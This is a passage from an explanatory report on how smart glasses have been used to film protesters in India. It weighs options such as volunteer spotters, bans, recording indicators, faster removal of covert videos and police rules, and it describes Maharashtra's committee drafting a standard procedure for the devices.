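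Volunteers are the cheapest option, and the trans rights protest already had them. They seem to have been looking for phones and ordinary cameras, but organisers could teach them to recognise the lens in the corner of a smart glasses frame. In Feminism in India, former cybercrime officer Ukkalam Rammohan Rao recommended similar training for security staff at sensitive public places. Parley might well have ignored a polite request, since he came to provoke people, but a volunteer could still have warned Shubnam, who could then have walked away.

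Volunteers would sometimes mistake ordinary spectacles for smart glasses and bother the people wearing them. They would also need to make allowances for reporters and for blind people who use smart glasses to find their way around. Volunteers have no authority over the police.

Some Indian temples already enforce on-site bans on smart glasses. In June 2026, security staff at the Mahakaleshwar temple in Ujjain confiscated a visitor's Meta glasses, and Feminism in India mentions earlier cases at the Padmanabhaswamy temple in Kerala and the Jagannath temple in Puri. The authorities released the wearers after establishing that they had not been recording. These cases show that guards can spot the glasses but may also detain people who have done nothing wrong.

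A temple has its own guards and already restricts cameras, but at Jantar Mantar the police would probably enforce a ban on smart glasses. They could search protesters for the glasses while wearing their own, and an officer who disliked being filmed might stretch the ban to cover phones. A ban set by the organisers would be less open to abuse but harder to enforce.

Other countries are considering wider bans. The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, says Norway plans to propose a temporary ban on using AI glasses where the public regularly gathers, including public events. New York's state courts already make visitors hand over smart glasses at the entrance, even those with prescription lenses. Someone who needs the lenses to see might manage without them for an hour in a courthouse, but could hardly do so on a march.

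**A clearer recording signal**, such as a brighter light or a sound, might have alerted Shubnam or a volunteer to Parley's camera. It might also have led Parley to leave the glasses at home, because his kind of prank works better when the other person doesn't know they're being filmed. But slogans could easily drown out a sound, and new standards would not change the glasses people already own unless the manufacturer could update them. Fortune described Meta's July update against tampering as being for the second-generation glasses.

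With a clear recording signal, the women who said officers had filmed them in wet clothes could have had evidence rather than suspicion. But the signal would not have stopped an officer who didn't mind being seen filming, and it would also expose a protester trying to record police violence discreetly.

Wang and colleagues discuss stronger designs, including badges or gestures that tell a camera to stop recording. These work only if every manufacturer's cameras respond to the signal, and a badge could draw attention to the people who least want it. At a protest, police could also wear badges to stop protesters from filming them using force.

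**Faster removal.** Quick removal would have made the biggest difference to Shubnam. Taking the clip down within a day or two would probably have prevented many of its views on Instagram and some of the copies, though not the recording. Speed alone would not have been enough, because Instagram at first found nothing wrong with the clip, as it did with the Khan Market video.

The baton footage shows the risk of removing videos quickly. One of the videos that Alt News used became unavailable in India on the evening of 21 July, about 26 hours after the protester filmed it. Alt News did not report who had blocked it or why. If nobody had saved a copy, the police denial would have been harder to disprove. A faster procedure should therefore apply only when private people report covert videos of themselves, and should exclude videos of officers on duty. Platforms would still make mistakes and would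 need to restore wrongly removed videos quickly.

Delhi Police could ban officers from wearing their own smart glasses on duty, label and log the pairs it issues, and publish how long it keeps the footage. These rules would be a small burden on the police, who already have body cameras, vans and fixed cameras. They would also make it easier to investigate a complaint about an officer filming women at close range.

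It would do much less to prevent identification. Most of the 2,873 matches probably came from other cameras, so students would still have faced facial recognition even if no officer had worn the glasses. Protecting them from that requires limits on facial matching, whatever device takes the picture. A police rule also wouldn't cover the college officials whom students at Lady Shri Ram College, according to ThePrint, accused of recording them, so the college would need its own rule.

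### What Indian authorities have proposed

As of early December 2026, no central ministry or regulator in India appears to have proposed a rule specifically on smart glasses. The IT ministry's report on AI governance recommended building on existing laws and looking for gaps as the technology develops, according to Feminism in India. By contrast, the Dutch privacy regulator studied six types of smart glasses and in November advised consumers not to buy any, according to the Express Tribune report.

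Parliament has acted only to protect its own members, not people protesting nearby at Jantar Mantar. NDTV's *No Smart Spectacles, Pen Cameras In Parliament To Protect Privacy, MPs Told* reported that in December 2025 the Lok Sabha Secretariat urged MPs not to use devices such as smart spectacles, pen cameras and smart watches in the Parliament complex, because they could compromise members' privacy and breach parliamentary privilege.

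Government rules may have some public support. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026), run with Stanford University, consulted 250 people in India and 300 in the United States. The Indian participants slightly preferred that governments decide how people use wearables in public, while the Americans preferred to leave it to individuals. Meta's summary does not mention protests, where people may want protection from the government itself.

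Maharashtra has taken the most concrete official step. Its Home Department set up a committee on 20 August to write a standard procedure for smart glasses and other wearable devices, according to Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra Forms Panel To Frame SOP For Use Of AI-Powered Smart Glasses*. The committee's only member, the head of the state's cyber police, is to assess recording, livestreaming and facial recognition, then recommend where people may and may not use the devices. The places under review include colleges, police stations, religious sites and "other public places", which could include protest grounds.

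A minister, Yogesh Kadam, had earlier promised the state assembly an expert committee on the use of AI in general, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days* (2026). The promise came amid opposition complaints about facial recognition that the government had installed in the legislature building without consent. The August committee has a narrower subject, and its published tasks include training security staff to deal with other people's devices, but not limiting what police officers may wear.

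The committee's report is due around 20 December 2026. Any rules that follow would apply in Maharashtra but not in Delhi, where the police answer to the central government.
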